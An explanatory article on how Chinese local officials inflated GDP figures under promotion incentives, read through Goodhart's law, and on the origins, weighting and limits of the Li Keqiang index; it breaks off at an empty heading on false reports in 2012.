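# Inflated provincial GDP in China and the Li Keqiang index: a case of Goodhart's law

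## What Li Keqiang said in 2007, and why officials' careers depended on GDP

The Li Keqiang index is a weighted average of the growth rates of three Chinese statistics: electricity consumption, rail freight and bank loans. The Economist created it in 2010 as a rough check on China's official figures for gross domestic product (GDP). It is named after Li Keqiang, who told an American ambassador in 2007, before he became China's premier, that he trusted those three numbers more than GDP. From the 1990s, the Communist Party judged local officials for promotion largely on the economic growth their jurisdictions reported, and many of them reported growth that had not happened. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once rewards or controls depend on it.

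### The dinner in Beijing

On 12 March 2007 Li had dinner at the Beijing residence of the US ambassador, Clark Randt. Li was then Party secretary of Liaoning, the top official in that northeastern province, and was in Beijing for the annual session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Randt's account went to Washington three days later as a confidential cable, number 07BEIJING1760, which WikiLeaks published in December 2010. Most of the cable concerns housing, corruption and trade.

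According to US Embassy Beijing's *Cablegate* (2007), Li called GDP figures "man-made" and therefore unreliable. He spoke almost entirely in Chinese, occasionally correcting his interpreter, so "man-made" is an English rendering. He judged Liaoning's economy by electricity consumption (up 10% the year before), rail cargo volume, and the amount of loans disbursed. He said with a smile that all other figures, especially GDP, were "for reference only."

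According to Randt, Li trusted the rail cargo figures because railways charge by weight, and the bank lending figures because banks charge interest. A false entry in either series would therefore conflict with someone's accounts. A railway that recorded cargo it never carried, for example, would have to explain the missing fees. Randt recorded no reason for trusting the electricity figures, though metered bills would provide a similar check. GDP growth has no comparable payments to check it against.

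Earlier in the conversation, Li had cited Liaoning's official growth rate for 2006, 12.8%, which was 2.8 points higher than the growth in electricity use. This gap illustrates the comparison he was making, but it proves little, because GDP can grow faster than electricity use without anyone inflating the figures, for instance when shops and offices expand faster than steelworks.

Li's remark about "man-made" figures referred to his own province, Liaoning. The sentence names no territory, but it comes directly between a discussion of Liaoning's incomes and Li's method for judging Liaoning's economy. Later accounts have often applied the remark to all of China, starting with the first press reports. AFP's *Top Chinese official says some economic data 'man-made'* (2010) opened with "the country's economic data", and VOA's *Top Chinese Official Quoted Calling Economic Data 'Man-Made'* opened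 in nearly the same words, although both went on to describe a provincial leader measuring growth in his province. Fortune's *The ABCs of PRC GDP* (2018) described the unreliable figures simply as China's.

The political scientist Jeremy Wallace, who uses the passage as an epigraph, also inserts a note wrongly identifying Li as executive vice-premier at the time. Late in 2007, a Hoover Institution forecast of the next cabinet still listed Li as Liaoning's Party secretary and predicted that he would become vice-premier the following year.

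The correction matters because of what it does to the remark. A vice-premier who doubts GDP is a national leader complaining about his subordinates' numbers. Li was the subordinate. The embassy had him down as a front runner for the Politburo that autumn, and he was telling a foreign diplomat that he did not believe a figure on which his own record rested. (Liaoning's governor admitted in 2017 to false figures, but for 2011 to 2014, after Li had left.)

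### Who promotes whom

Gross domestic product is the market value of all final goods and services that an economy produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Statisticians can't observe it directly, so they estimate it from company reports, surveys and administrative records, then adjust for price changes. Every step involves some judgement.

China has five levels of government: the centre, the provinces, the prefectures (most of them cities with their surrounding countryside), the counties and urban districts, and the townships. The provincial level has 31 units, including the autonomous regions and the few large cities that answer directly to the centre. Each province has a Party secretary and a governor, and each city has a Party secretary and a mayor. According to *Mayors' Promotion Incentives and Subnational-level GDP Manipulation in China* (Zeng and Zhou, 2023), the secretary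 handles organisation and politics, while the mayor runs the government day to day, with economic growth as the first priority. The mayor works under the secretary's guidance, and a mayor who is promoted usually becomes Party secretary of a city of the same rank.

Officials' careers depend on the level above them. A province's organisation department, the Party's personnel office, manages the mayors in that province, and the central leadership manages provincial secretaries and governors. During the 2000s and early 2010s, an official of mayor's rank who had reached 58 could no longer be promoted to vice-provincial level. Formal terms were five years, but Zeng and Zhou put a mayor's average stay at about three. Turnover at provincial level was similarly fast. Of the 62 secretaries and governors in office in June 2010, 48 had taken up their posts in 2007 or later. Ambitious officials therefore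 needed quick results, and growth rates were published every year.

In 1993 the Party's central Organization Department set a national policy for evaluating officials at all levels on political integrity, competence, diligence and actual achievements. Zeng and Zhou, drawing on earlier work by Maria Edin, report that achievements carried more than 60% of the weight and that evaluators generally measured them by local GDP growth. The Central Committee restated these principles in its 2002 guidelines for selecting officials. Its 2014 guidelines reduced the role of GDP and gave more weight to environmental protection, political loyalty and government debt.

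Growth dominated while the older rules lasted because it could be measured and ranked. Diligence and integrity are matters of opinion, so a superior had little evidence to defend a promotion on those grounds. Government reports and provincial yearbooks ranked the provinces on GDP growth, steel production and even miles of new road. Researchers call the resulting system a promotion contest, or promotion tournament, in which superiors compare officials of the same rank and promote those with the better results. Zeng and Zhou liken provincial and city leaders to middle managers in a large corporation, each responsible for the performance of one division.

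### The people who kept the score

Wallace (2014) points out a flaw in this system in *Juking the Stats?*: the officials whom the centre judged by GDP had some power over the bureaucrats who produced the local GDP estimates. Leaders in Beijing used the growth rate because they could not inspect every province closely, but this also made the rate hard for them to check.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more and wants something different. The trouble lay in whom local statisticians answered to, so hiring more of them would not have solved it. China's statistical system already had about 80,000 employees and a support staff of similar size. National GDP is a partial exception, because the National Bureau of Statistics calculates it independently rather than simply adding up the provincial totals. A false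 figure from Liaoning therefore does not necessarily carry straight over into the national figure, which is another reason for reading Li's remark narrowly.

The Party had met the problem before, during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialisation and collective farming that began in 1958. Local officials over-reported grain harvests to win praise from above. The central government believed them and took its normal percentage of the reported harvest for the cities. Because the real harvest was smaller, farmers had to make up the difference from grain they would have eaten. Together with the campaign's other policies, Wallace writes, this caused a famine that killed about thirty million people. Inflated GDP reports do not take away people's food, but in both cases superiors act on a number because the people with an interest in it have vouched for it.

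### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, gave the general version in 1975. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He was writing about monetary policy, where relations that had held in past data broke down when the authorities tried to use them to set policy. The wording most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities.

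Goodhart's statement is about a relation between two quantities, and it can come true without anybody cheating. Strathern's version focuses on the measure itself and the people being measured. The Chinese case fits both. In Goodhart's terms, the regularity is the link between a province's reported and actual growth, and the pressure comes from the promotion rules.

The central government wanted real economic development in each locality but could not measure it directly, so it used reported GDP growth as a proxy. Reported growth became a target when the Party tied officials' careers to it. Li's three figures were also proxies, but at that dinner he was describing how he formed his own opinion, and he mentioned no reward that depended on them.

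An official can raise a GDP figure by changing the economy or by changing only the reported number. Changing the economy can mean useful investment or building things that nobody needs, since construction counts towards GDP either way. Wallace distinguishes a "real" political business cycle, in which politicians manipulate the economy around moments of political change, from a "reported" one, which exists only in the statistics. Li's complaint that GDP figures were "man-made" was about the second kind of manipulation.

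### Did growth really win promotions?

The Party's rules made growth a criterion for promotion, but researchers have argued for two decades about whether the people who decided on promotions followed those rules.

The case that officials' careers depended on GDP goes back to *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005). The paper compared the turnover of top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995, classified as promotion, transfer at the same level or termination, with economic performance. Better performance went with a higher likelihood of promotion and a lower likelihood of termination. By January 2022, the paper had 2,964 citations in English and 5,887 in Chinese. However, its data end only two years after the 1993 evaluation policy, so nearly all of its evidence predates the rules that people usually cite it to explain.

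Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) reached the opposite conclusion in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*. They built a biographical database of members of the Central Committee, the few hundred people from whom the top leadership is drawn, and examined what predicted their rank within the Party at the congresses from 1982 to 2002. Because outsiders can observe those ranks only in part, they developed a Bayesian method that could handle an incomplete ordering. They found no evidence that strong growth earned a higher rank at any of the congresses. Ties to top leaders' factions, education and the revenue a province collected all mattered substantially. Collecting revenue is also a kind of performance, but one that directly funds the state. *Meritocracy or Patronage*, a study of provincial officials from 1978 to 2020, similarly found that work ties with central leaders raised their chances of promotion,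 while economic performance did not.

The 2005 and 2012 papers measure slightly different things, a better post and a higher Party rank, and an official can gain one without the other. Still, the wider evidence at provincial level leans against Li and Zhou. In *Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour?* (2023), Pang, Keng and Zhang tabulated ten attempts to test the promotion contest, some of them covering several levels of government. Two of the six provincial studies found a significant effect, and one of those two used growth in revenue contributions instead of GDP. One of the five prefecture studies found an effect, as did both county studies. The most direct challenge to Li and Zhou is Michael Wiebe's 2020 reanalysis, which covered the same period at provincial level, 1979 to 1995, and found no significant effect, although Wiebe had to work without their original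 data.

The rough pattern is that performance matters more for junior officials than for senior ones, which Pang and colleagues attribute to junior officials having yet to prove themselves. The evidence on city officials remains disputed. Zeng and Zhou, using data on mayors from 2003 to 2013, found that those who reported higher GDP growth were more likely to be promoted, regardless of changes in their cities' brightness at night, which satellites record and mayors cannot falsify. If that is right, their superiors were rewarding the reported figure itself.

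Pang and colleagues think the debate has focused on the wrong question, because an incentive may exist without changing what officials do. Officials can also rise by cultivating patrons, displaying loyalty or paying bribes, and will choose whatever works best for the effort. Using the budgets and borrowing of prefecture-level cities from 2000 to 2015 as a measure of effort, they found that stiffer competition for promotion made no significant difference. This finding seriously weakens the theory that this competition produced China's growth. It does much less to weaken the suspicion that the competition produced false figures, because a mayor can falsify a growth rate without spending or borrowing any money.

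Wallace had already given the reply that matters most here. Even if GDP is only a secondary concern in promotions, he argues, officials may inflate it to be sure that they have done everything possible for their chances. The argument follows from his account of the costs. What restrains a falsifier is the penalty on exposure, which can run from a reprimand to arrest, multiplied by the likelihood of exposure. In symbols, inflating pays when

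Δp × V > q × C

where Δp is the gain in the probability of promotion, V the value of the promotion to the official, q the probability of getting caught and C the cost of getting caught. Shih and colleagues give good grounds for thinking that Δp was small near the top. But q was small as well, in a country without a free press and with local statisticians who answered to the official in question, and a small gain is enough to tempt somebody who runs almost no risk. An official did not even need to know Δp. With rivals of the same rank possibly inflating theirs, an honest figure could look like failure.

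## How provincial growth figures were inflated, and how researchers measured it

An official who needed a higher growth rate could borrow money to produce output that nobody needed, but it was cheaper to report output that did not exist. *Career Incentives and GDP Falsification* (Ni and Jiang, 2024) cites anecdotal evidence that local statistics bureaus had to show their figures to the local government, which could adjust them, before sending them to higher authorities. *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation* (Nian, 2023) describes how officials could also press firms to overstate their income, or count the output of local firms' branches elsewhere. In 2012, Henglan, in Guangdong province, reported industrial output of 8.51 billion yuan, but auditors from the National Bureau of Statistics found 2.22 billion.

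### Inflation that fools nobody

*The Mandarin Model of Growth* (Xiong, 2018) shows that officials would have reason to inflate their growth figures even if their superiors expected it. The simplest explanation, that officials lied and their superiors believed them, is therefore not the only one.

In Xiong's model, a region's output depends on its governor's ability, its infrastructure, a shock that hits the whole country, and luck. The central government wants to know which governors are able, but sees only the output they report. It compares the regions to allow for the national shock and treats a higher report as a sign of ability. If y is the logarithm of true output, the governor reports

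y′ = y + φ

where φ is the overstatement (a φ of 0.1 means roughly 10%).

The cost of overstating is tax. The local government collects tax at rate τ on actual output Y, but has to pay the centre a share τc of *reported* output. It keeps

T = τY × (1 − (τc/τ) × e^φ)

Suppose that a province's true output is 100, and that its government collects 20% of true output in tax and hands over 10% of reported output to the central government. A governor who reports honestly collects 20, hands over 10 and keeps 10. A governor who reports 110 still collects 20 but hands over 11 and keeps 9, so overstating output by 10% reduces the provincial budget by 10%.

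In the model, the central government works out how much a governor in that position will inflate GDP and subtracts that amount from the reported figure, so the inflation gains governors nothing. They keep inflating because the centre would make the same deduction from an honest report and conclude that the governor was a poor one. Economists call this signal jamming. Xiong compares it to company managers overstating earnings to investors who expect them to. If the model is right, governors would still have had reason to inflate GDP even if Li's superiors had shared all his doubts about it.

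Xiong proves that governors overstate more when they care more about promotion, and less when the central government's tax rate is higher. Tax is the only deterrent in the model. Xiong left out the risk of exposure, which Wallace considers the main restraint, so the equation is a better guide to the direction of the incentive than to its size.

### Growth bought with debt

Xiong then extends the model to let governors borrow. The same career concerns lead them to borrow too much, because infrastructure raises output during their own term, while repayment comes due in the next. Xiong found that provinces that overstated GDP more also had more debt, so officials seem to have used overstatement and borrowing together.

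In *Taming Cycles*, Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025) estimated how much localities spent to reach their growth targets. Each level of government sets its own target every year. Provinces usually aim above the national target, and cities aim above their province's. Both raise targets quickly in booms but lower them slowly in slowdowns. This did little harm in the 2000s, because national growth easily beat the official target. After 2010, growth slowed and many local governments missed their targets.

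For each percentage point by which a province missed its target, infrastructure investment rose by about 0.4% of GDP. For each point by which a city missed, land sales rose by about 0.07% of GDP and, after 2010, local government debt rose by 0.76% of GDP. SCCEI's *How China’s GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, puts the average city's accumulated shortfall from 2011 to 2019 at 18.4 percentage points. Multiplying that by 0.76 gives Chang and colleagues' main result, that over-optimistic targets added debt worth 14% of GDP. They consider this conservative because it leaves out cities that borrowed and reached their targets. The estimate depends on applying one average response to every city and year.

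These results seem to conflict with those of Pang and colleagues, who found no effect on city budgets and borrowing, but one paper measures pressure by the strength of a mayor's rivals and the other by how far the city is below its target. Mayors know how far below target their city is, but may not know how strong their rivals are.

GDP growth also became less informative. From 2002 to 2008, an extra percentage point of provincial growth was associated with 1.8 points more revenue growth at listed firms and 0.9 points more growth in retail sales. From 2011 to 2019, both relationships were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chang and colleagues think that debt-funded projects had stopped bringing wider prosperity, and they cite the investment and borrowing as evidence that the reported growth was not merely overreporting. The lost correlations don't show which explanation is right,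 since invented output would not raise retail sales either. Rogoff (2025), in *Discussion of "Taming Cycles"*, agreed that stimulus had distorted the meaning of output growth even if nobody was overreporting it.

Beijing is still dealing with the debt. Cheng (2026) reported in *China Names and Shames Local Officials Over Hidden Debt Violations* that the Party's discipline commission and the finance ministry publicised six cases in September 2026 of officials held to account for hidden local borrowing.

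### Provinces that add up to more than the country

The plainest sign of false reporting is arithmetical. From 2004, according to earlier studies that Xiong cites, the provinces' GDPs routinely summed to about 5% more than national GDP. Growth rates show the same pattern. Ni and Jiang calculated weighted averages of reported growth for 1999 to 2016:

| Level of government | Average reported growth |
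|---|---|
| Prefectures | 11.73% |
| Provinces | 11.06% |
| Nation | 9.33% |

Ni and Jiang attribute the widening gap to stronger incentives and weaker supervision at the lower levels. The gap may also have innocent causes. Xinhua's *China to promote unified regional calculation of GDP* (2020) reports that the Bureau blamed differing accounting methods. Two provinces may both count a company that operates in each of them. Such double counting would also get worse at lower levels, because smaller territories have more firms that straddle a border.

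The national figure may also have been too low. Wallace notes that the 2004 economic census found the provinces' growth rates to be about right on average. Services had been growing fast and were hard to measure, and economists disagree about how far the provinces' errors were in the right direction by luck. But correct provincial figures should add up to slightly less than national GDP, which includes some government institutions that no province counts, according to China Daily's *China to issue revised local GDP numbers under unified accounting*.

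The gap in growth rates is also too large to be explained by invented output accumulating each year. An excess of 1.7 percentage points a year from 1999 to 2016 would have compounded to put the provinces' combined GDP about 30% above the national figure, but it was 5% above. Later revisions probably removed some of the excess. Some provinces may also have understated inflation, which raises reported real growth but not GDP in current yuan.

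Better evidence of manipulation comes from results close to the targets. Ni and Jiang cite work by Lyu and colleagues (2018), who found that prefectures just met or just beat their growth targets about five times as often as they just missed them, and provinces about four times as often. Differences in accounting would not make results cluster just above a target, but last-minute spending could, so this pattern does not show whether officials falsified the figures or raised growth by spending more.

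### Testing for false growth with electricity and night lights

To separate them, researchers need a second measure of the economy and a reason to expect more lying in some cases than in others. Wallace used electricity as the second measure. Officials should be keenest to impress when their superiors are deciding on posts, so Wallace compared years in which a province changed its Party secretary or governor with other years. The data covered 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009.

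Wallace subtracted growth in electricity consumption from reported GDP growth. The difference was 0.90 to 1.02 percentage points larger in years of turnover, depending on which other factors he controlled for. Three of the four estimates were significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. In quarterly data, for which he had to use electricity production instead of consumption, the difference was 1.2 to 1.6 points larger.

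Wallace still found the turnover effect after controlling for the size of the service sector and the growth of construction. These controls were needed because departing leaders might really have stimulated the economy in sectors that use little power. Zeng and Zhou object to subtracting one growth rate from the other, because this assumes that GDP and electricity use grow one for one. The test also misses constant inflation, so it would not detect a province that added two points to its growth figure every year, with or without a change of leader.

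Zeng and Zhou used the age limit on promotion to make a sharper comparison. Mayors aged 57 had one last chance of promotion, while those aged 58 had almost none. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a sudden drop in reported growth between those ages should come from losing the incentive of promotion. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. From 2003 to 2013, reported growth was 3.4 percentage points higher in cities whose mayors were still eligible. Growth in night lights was only 0.5 points higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

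This evidence is persuasive only if satellites would have picked up a real boom. Zeng and Zhou tested that using a 2005 tightening of pollution rules, which cut GDP growth in the affected cities by about 1.5 points and growth in lights by about 1.2. At that rate, 3.4 points of real growth should have raised the growth of lights by nearly 3 points, but the margin of error around their estimate for lights extends only to about 1.9. Their check on electricity is much weaker. The estimated effect is close to zero, but the margin of error is about 4 points either way, too wide to rule out a real boom.

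The inflation was in manufacturing and services, at around 4 points each. Zeng and Zhou found none in agriculture, which has less weight in GDP and whose harvests the ministry already estimated by remote sensing. They also found that mayors who took over from a predecessor close to the age limit tended to report lower growth in their first year, with no matching dip in lights, though the size of this effect varies considerably with the sample. New mayors seem to have removed some of the existing exaggeration, which would help explain why the excess did not compound.

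The 3.4-point figure comes from only 295 annual observations in 115 cities. When Zeng and Zhou widened the age range from 55–60 to 51–60, the figure fell to 2.2 points and was significant only at the 10% level. The 3.4-point figure is also for mayors at their last chance of promotion, and younger mayors may have inflated their figures less.

After 2013, GDP counted for less in promotions. Between 2014 and 2018 mayors still had good reason to care about the age limit, since the chance of promotion was 53% at 57 and 11% at 58, but the jump in reported growth had disappeared. This is consistent with Goodhart's law working in reverse, with a measure recovering once rewards no longer depend on it. However, the later sample is also small and does not rule out an effect of 2 points. Weaker rewards may not be the only cause either, because from 2012 larger firms had to send their raw figures directly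 to the National Bureau of Statistics.

### What the officials confessed to

Falsification did not end in 2013, as two of the three best-known confessions concern figures for 2016. The officials were talking about different statistics, though later accounts often describe all three confessions as admissions of false GDP.

In January 2017 Liaoning's governor, Chen Qiufa, told the provincial legislature that cities and counties had fabricated *fiscal* data. Caixin Global's *What's Behind China's Mass Fabrication of Official Figures?* gives the period as 2011 to 2014 and traces the usual figure for the inflation, at least 20%, to an earlier investigation of fiscal revenue in Liaoning and two neighbouring provinces. Zeng and Zhou apply that figure to GDP as well. According to Caixin Global, local officials could fake revenue by encouraging a company to write invoices for sales that had never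 happened, taxing the imaginary income, and returning the tax as a subsidy.

In January 2018, Inner Mongolia's government cut its figure for 2016 industrial value added by 290 billion yuan, or 40%, according to Caixin Global's *Fudged Numbers Revealed as Officials' Performance Redefined*. Industrial value added, a component of GDP, is the value of what industry produces minus the value of the inputs it buys. Zeng and Zhou mention only the false fiscal revenue that the region also admitted to reporting.

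Binhai, a district of Tianjin, was the only place to restate GDP itself, lowering its 2016 figure by 33%. Part of the cut came from a new method that left out some activities of companies registered in Binhai but operating elsewhere, so not all of the 33% was fraud. Zeng and Zhou attribute the confession to the whole of Tianjin, giving 335 billion yuan as roughly 30% of its GDP, and Xiong also lists Tianjin among the provinces that confessed. This cannot be right, because 335 billion is only 18% of the 1.88 trillion yuan that Tianjin was reporting as its GDP for 2018.

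Officials had practical reasons to confess. Caixin Global cites pressure from Party discipline inspectors and fear that a coming economic census would expose the figures anyway. Xiong adds that some provinces had run short of tax revenue, which is what restrains governors in the model. A new leader also gains from lowering a predecessor's figures, since later growth then starts from a smaller base. The confessions are good evidence of large-scale falsification in these places, but weak evidence of how common it was elsewhere.

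### Taking the numbers away from local officials

The best-measured remedy is a 2009 reform that Nian studied. Since 2005 the National Bureau of Statistics had kept survey teams in 40% of counties to collect data on things like prices and harvests. The Bureau appointed and paid the teams, so they did not answer to local leaders. In 2009 it told them to look for falsified statistics as well. Because the Bureau had not considered fraud when choosing the counties, Nian could compare them with the rest before and after the change.

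Inflation, measured as reported growth beyond what night lights would predict, fell by 0.58 points more in counties with teams, or about 5% of average reported growth. Nian got similar results using the locations of older survey teams, which the authorities had assigned at random in 1984. Bank lending and the number of new firms also rose, which is consistent with leaders shifting some of their effort to the real economy. The teams had less effect where institutions were poor, and less on leaders with strong career concerns, who had the most to gain from false figures.

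A decade later, the Bureau brought provincial GDP under a unified calculation, starting with the figures for 2019. Lee reported in *China’s provinces revise 2018 GDP estimates amid questions about economic data quality* that all 31 provinces revised their 2018 GDP, at least 12 of them downward. Tianjin's figure was cut by 29%, Heilongjiang's by 21% and Liaoning's by 7%. Some of this was a correction for differing methods, so these percentages do not measure fraud either.

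Unified calculation makes it harder for a province to alter the final sum, but a county can still tell a factory what to report. In April 2024, the Bureau's head, Kang, presented a draft amendment to the statistics law and told legislators that falsification still occurred in some places and that penalties were too low (*关于《中华人民共和国统计法（修正草案）》的说明*, 2024). The draft raised the maximum fine to 500,000 yuan and held local leaders responsible for fraud in their territory, according to Trivium China's *Lawmakers aim to better combat data fraud* (2024). The legislature passed the amendment that September. Article 12 of the *Statistics Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (NPC Standing Committee, 2024, English text) forbids anyone to gain promotion through false statistics.

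The law also makes local governments responsible for preventing and punishing fraud, as Reuters' *China amends statistics law to combat data fraud* notes, so the people who benefit from fraud are partly responsible for enforcement. A disciplinary notice from July 2026, in Xinhua's *中央层面整治形式主义为基层减负专项工作机制办公室 中央纪委办公厅公开通报3起整治形式主义为基层减负典型问题* (2026), describes the result in Zhangzhou and Nanping, two cities in Fujian province. In 2025 some of their counties and districts delivered "guidance numbers" in sealed envelopes or filled in companies' returns for them. The National Bureau of Statistics told the two cities that it had found falsification in three places in their areas, but the cities still rated all three "excellent" for the year. In another Zhangzhou district, reported industrial output for January to May 2026 was off by 28%, and officials had told half-idle factories not to report less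 than the year before.

Regulators have since increased the penalties for companies that go along with this. From 1 December 2026, the Bureau publicly lists serious offenders for one to three years instead of one, according to *我国进一步完善统计严重失信企业信息公示制度* (Wang, 2026).

Officials have meanwhile falsified other figures on which their superiors judge them. In November 2026 Xinhua carried another notice under the same title as July's, about Cangzhou, a city in Hebei province that had set very high targets for outside investment and online sales. City departments scored the counties on these targets without verifying the results. Just before the assessment, Suning county had local firms take on shareholders from other provinces, and it counted 17 such deals as investment projects. One shareholder put in 1,000 yuan for a 0.02% stake. In Qing county, officials got online retailers to overstate their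 sales and made up payment records to match. Inspectors checked five of the larger retailers and found false figures at four.

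## The Li Keqiang index, and what happened when electricity use became a target

The Economist published its index on 9 December 2010, within days of the cable's release. According to its *How to measure China's true economic growth* (2023), the newspaper thought it would be fun to combine Li's three indicators and see what they revealed about the whole country. Li's remarks were about Liaoning, and the cable records no formula for combining his three figures.

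The usual formula is:

index = (w₁ × loan growth) + (w₂ × electricity growth) + (w₃ × freight growth)

The three growth rates cover the past year, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. If bank loans grew by 12%, electricity use grew by 4% and rail freight did not change, equal weights would give (12 + 4 + 0) ÷ 3, or 5.3%. Weights of 60% for loans, 30% for electricity and 10% for freight would give 7.2 + 1.2 + 0, or 8.4%.

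Analysts have never agreed on the weights. Many use a simple average. CSIS's *Measurement Muddle*, a survey of Chinese growth data from a Washington think tank, gives the standard weights as 35% loans, 40% electricity and 25% freight. Bloomberg has used 40/40/20, as has the futures exchange operator CME Group, and researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arrived at roughly 60/30/10. The same invented economy looks quite different under each:

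| Weights (loans / electricity / freight) | Index |
|---|---|
| Equal | 5.3% |
| 35 / 40 / 25 (CSIS) | 5.8% |
| 40 / 40 / 20 (Bloomberg) | 6.4% |
| 60 / 30 / 10 (New York Fed) | 8.4% |

None of these results is a GDP growth rate. Loans are measured in yuan, electricity in kilowatt-hours and freight in tonnes, so their average growth is not the growth of any single quantity. Taniguchi (2015) noted in *克強指数はGDP統計よりも中国経済の実態を正確に反映するか* that The Economist's original version swung between −10% and +20%. Nobody thinks Chinese GDP growth varied that much. Turning the index into an estimate of GDP growth takes a further step, which usually uses official GDP figures.

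Banks mostly used the index to judge whether the economy was speeding up or slowing down. Bloomberg gave a version its own ticker, and National Australia Bank built another, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Li Keqiang Index reveals downturn in China’s economy is moderating*. In March 2015, MacroBusiness' *Li Keqiang index crashes* (2015) quoted Citi as saying that its version had hit a record low, largely because rail freight in February was 26.8% lower than a year earlier. Citi still forecast GDP growth of 6.7% for the quarter. By November 2016, Bloomberg Intelligence's version was at a three-year high, according to The China Project's *Li Keqiang Index jumps as China’s old economy roars back* (2016).

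### Using night lights to choose the weights

The slump of 2015 persuaded many investors that China's official growth rate, which barely moved, was false. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, tested that view by weighting economic indicators without relying on an analyst's opinion.

They used night lights to decide how much weight to give each official series. Lights are a poor measure of growth by themselves, but their errors come from weather and ageing satellites, while errors in official series come from misreporting and from statisticians' methods. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, a series that rises and falls with the lights must do so because both follow real growth. The series that follow the lights most closely should therefore get the most weight.

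Clark and his co-authors divided China into 27 provinces or groups of provinces and used data from 2004 to 2013. They compared provinces within the same year because a more sensitive satellite in 2010 had made the whole country seem to brighten. With the other two series held constant, an extra percentage point of growth in loans went with 0.275 points more growth in lights, compared with 0.153 for electricity and 0.035 for freight. Dividing each figure by their sum gives weights of 59% for loans, 33% for electricity and 8% for freight.

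Lights run on electricity, so errors in the two measures may not be independent. When Clark and his co-authors corrected for this, the weight on electricity fell and the weight on loans rose. Loans might also track light because banks lend to construction firms, whose sites are unusually bright, but controlling for the output of agriculture, industry and services left the result for loans unchanged.

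They then applied these weights to the national figures and converted the result into GDP growth. For the last quarter of 2015 they estimated 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.1% to 9.2%. The published official rate of 6.8% was 6.6% on their logarithmic scale. Equal weights would have given 6.3%. The estimate was higher because freight had collapsed while bank loans kept growing by 12% or 13% a year.

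With the weights that best fit the night-time lights, the index suggests that national growth was *higher* than Beijing reported, contrary to the common view that it exposes inflated growth. However, to convert their index into GDP growth, Clark and his co-authors fitted it to official GDP for 2005 to 2012. If official growth was two points too high throughout those years, their estimate for 2015 would be too high as well. In an example they give, Lombard Street Research, a forecasting firm, had recalculated Chinese growth with different price indices and got 2.9%, but the same conversion raised this to 6.8%. The paper is therefore reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in 2015, but it cannot show that official growth was about right before then.

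The estimate also depends on which series go into the index. Clark and his co-authors got 4.3% using the variables that Barclays tracked, which did not include bank loans. Adjusting for prices raised this to about 8.8%. They took this as support for their main result, but a method is not precise if such an adjustment can change its estimate by more than four points.

The choice of benchmark also affects which index fits best. Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel (2015), at the San Francisco Fed, used other countries' records of their exports to China, which Chinese officials cannot alter. Their best-fitting index combined electricity, rail freight, raw materials and retail sales. It left out bank loans, the series behind the 8.2% estimate.

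In a later paper, Clark, Dawson and Pinkovskiy (2020) accepted that their methods could not identify the true growth rate, and compared changes in growth instead. They found that the slowdowns of 2014–15 and 2017–19 were about twice as large as the official figures showed, and that a rebound in 2016 barely appeared in those figures. Official growth looked too smooth, but it was not necessarily too high on average, and whether it was is still disputed. The San Francisco Fed's *How Severe Is China's Slowdown?* cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues, based partly on value-added tax data, that growth from 2010 to 2016 was 1.8 percentage points a year lower than reported.

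Electricity use alone does not support the common view either. Taniguchi points out that between 2000 and 2014 China's real GDP grew 3.69-fold and its electricity use 4.12-fold. Electricity use grew faster than GDP in every year from 2000 to 2007, so anyone applying Li's method to the whole country in 2007 should have concluded that national GDP was understated. In Liaoning, by contrast, reported GDP grew 2.90-fold from 2004 to 2013, while electricity use grew only 1.97-fold.

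That gap looks less suspicious when compared with other provinces. In Xinjiang, in the far west, electricity use grew 5.78-fold over the same period, while reported GDP grew 2.55-fold. If electricity were the better measure, Xinjiang's economy would have grown by 21.5% a year instead of the reported 11.0%, which is hard to believe. Across the provinces, growth in electricity use was almost unrelated to growth in GDP, with a correlation of 0.15. Differences in industry could easily account for much of the mismatch.

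### How the index fails without any cheating

Industry used 72.8% of China's electricity in 2012 but produced only 38.4% of its GDP, according to Taniguchi. An index built on electricity and freight therefore follows industry much more closely than the economy as a whole. This bias was sensible for Liaoning in 2007 but became a problem as the country moved towards services. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, put services at about 42% of GDP when Li met the ambassador and at more than 50% by the end of 2015. It quoted the economist Nicholas Lardy, who explained that spending on services such as healthcare, education and entertainment creates little demand for power or freight. As premier, Li wrote in The Economist that power consumption, rail cargo and new bank credit had become less relevant for judging the economy.

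The Economist later defended its index against part of this criticism, arguing that if electricity use per unit of GDP falls steadily, analysts can allow for the trend and still learn from departures from it. That is right as long as the trend is steady, but the slump in freight in 2015 might have reflected a recession in heavy industry, a faster shift to services, or both, and analysts could not tell which from the index.

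Bank lending became less informative for a different reason. During the 2010s, more credit came from shadow finance, which is lending that does not appear on banks' balance sheets. The authorities alternately tolerated and restricted it, and when they restricted it, some of the lending moved back to the banks. Bank loans could therefore hold steady while businesses found it harder to borrow. From early 2017 to mid-2019, loan growth hardly changed although growth in total financing fell sharply. Clark and colleagues therefore replaced loans with M2, a broad measure of the money supply, in their 2020 paper.

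Both versions of the index worked poorly during the pandemic. Shops, airlines and the property market suffered much more than factories, electricity use or rail freight, so the index missed most of the damage. M2 even grew quickly in late 2022, because people were hoarding cash. The Economist concluded that the pandemic "really broke" its index, and suggested adding retail sales.

Analysts still publish the index, though not always as evidence of exaggerated growth. A chart in *Assessing China's economic health beyond GDP*, from the data company Macrobond, shows it higher than official GDP growth. Of the 15 economists CSIS interviewed about Chinese growth data, only one endorsed the index. Another complained that any index gets manipulated as soon as it becomes popular, and gave this one as an example. Popularity alone gives a county official no reason to manipulate anything, but officials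 have at times had a reason to interfere with electricity figures.

### False reports in 2012

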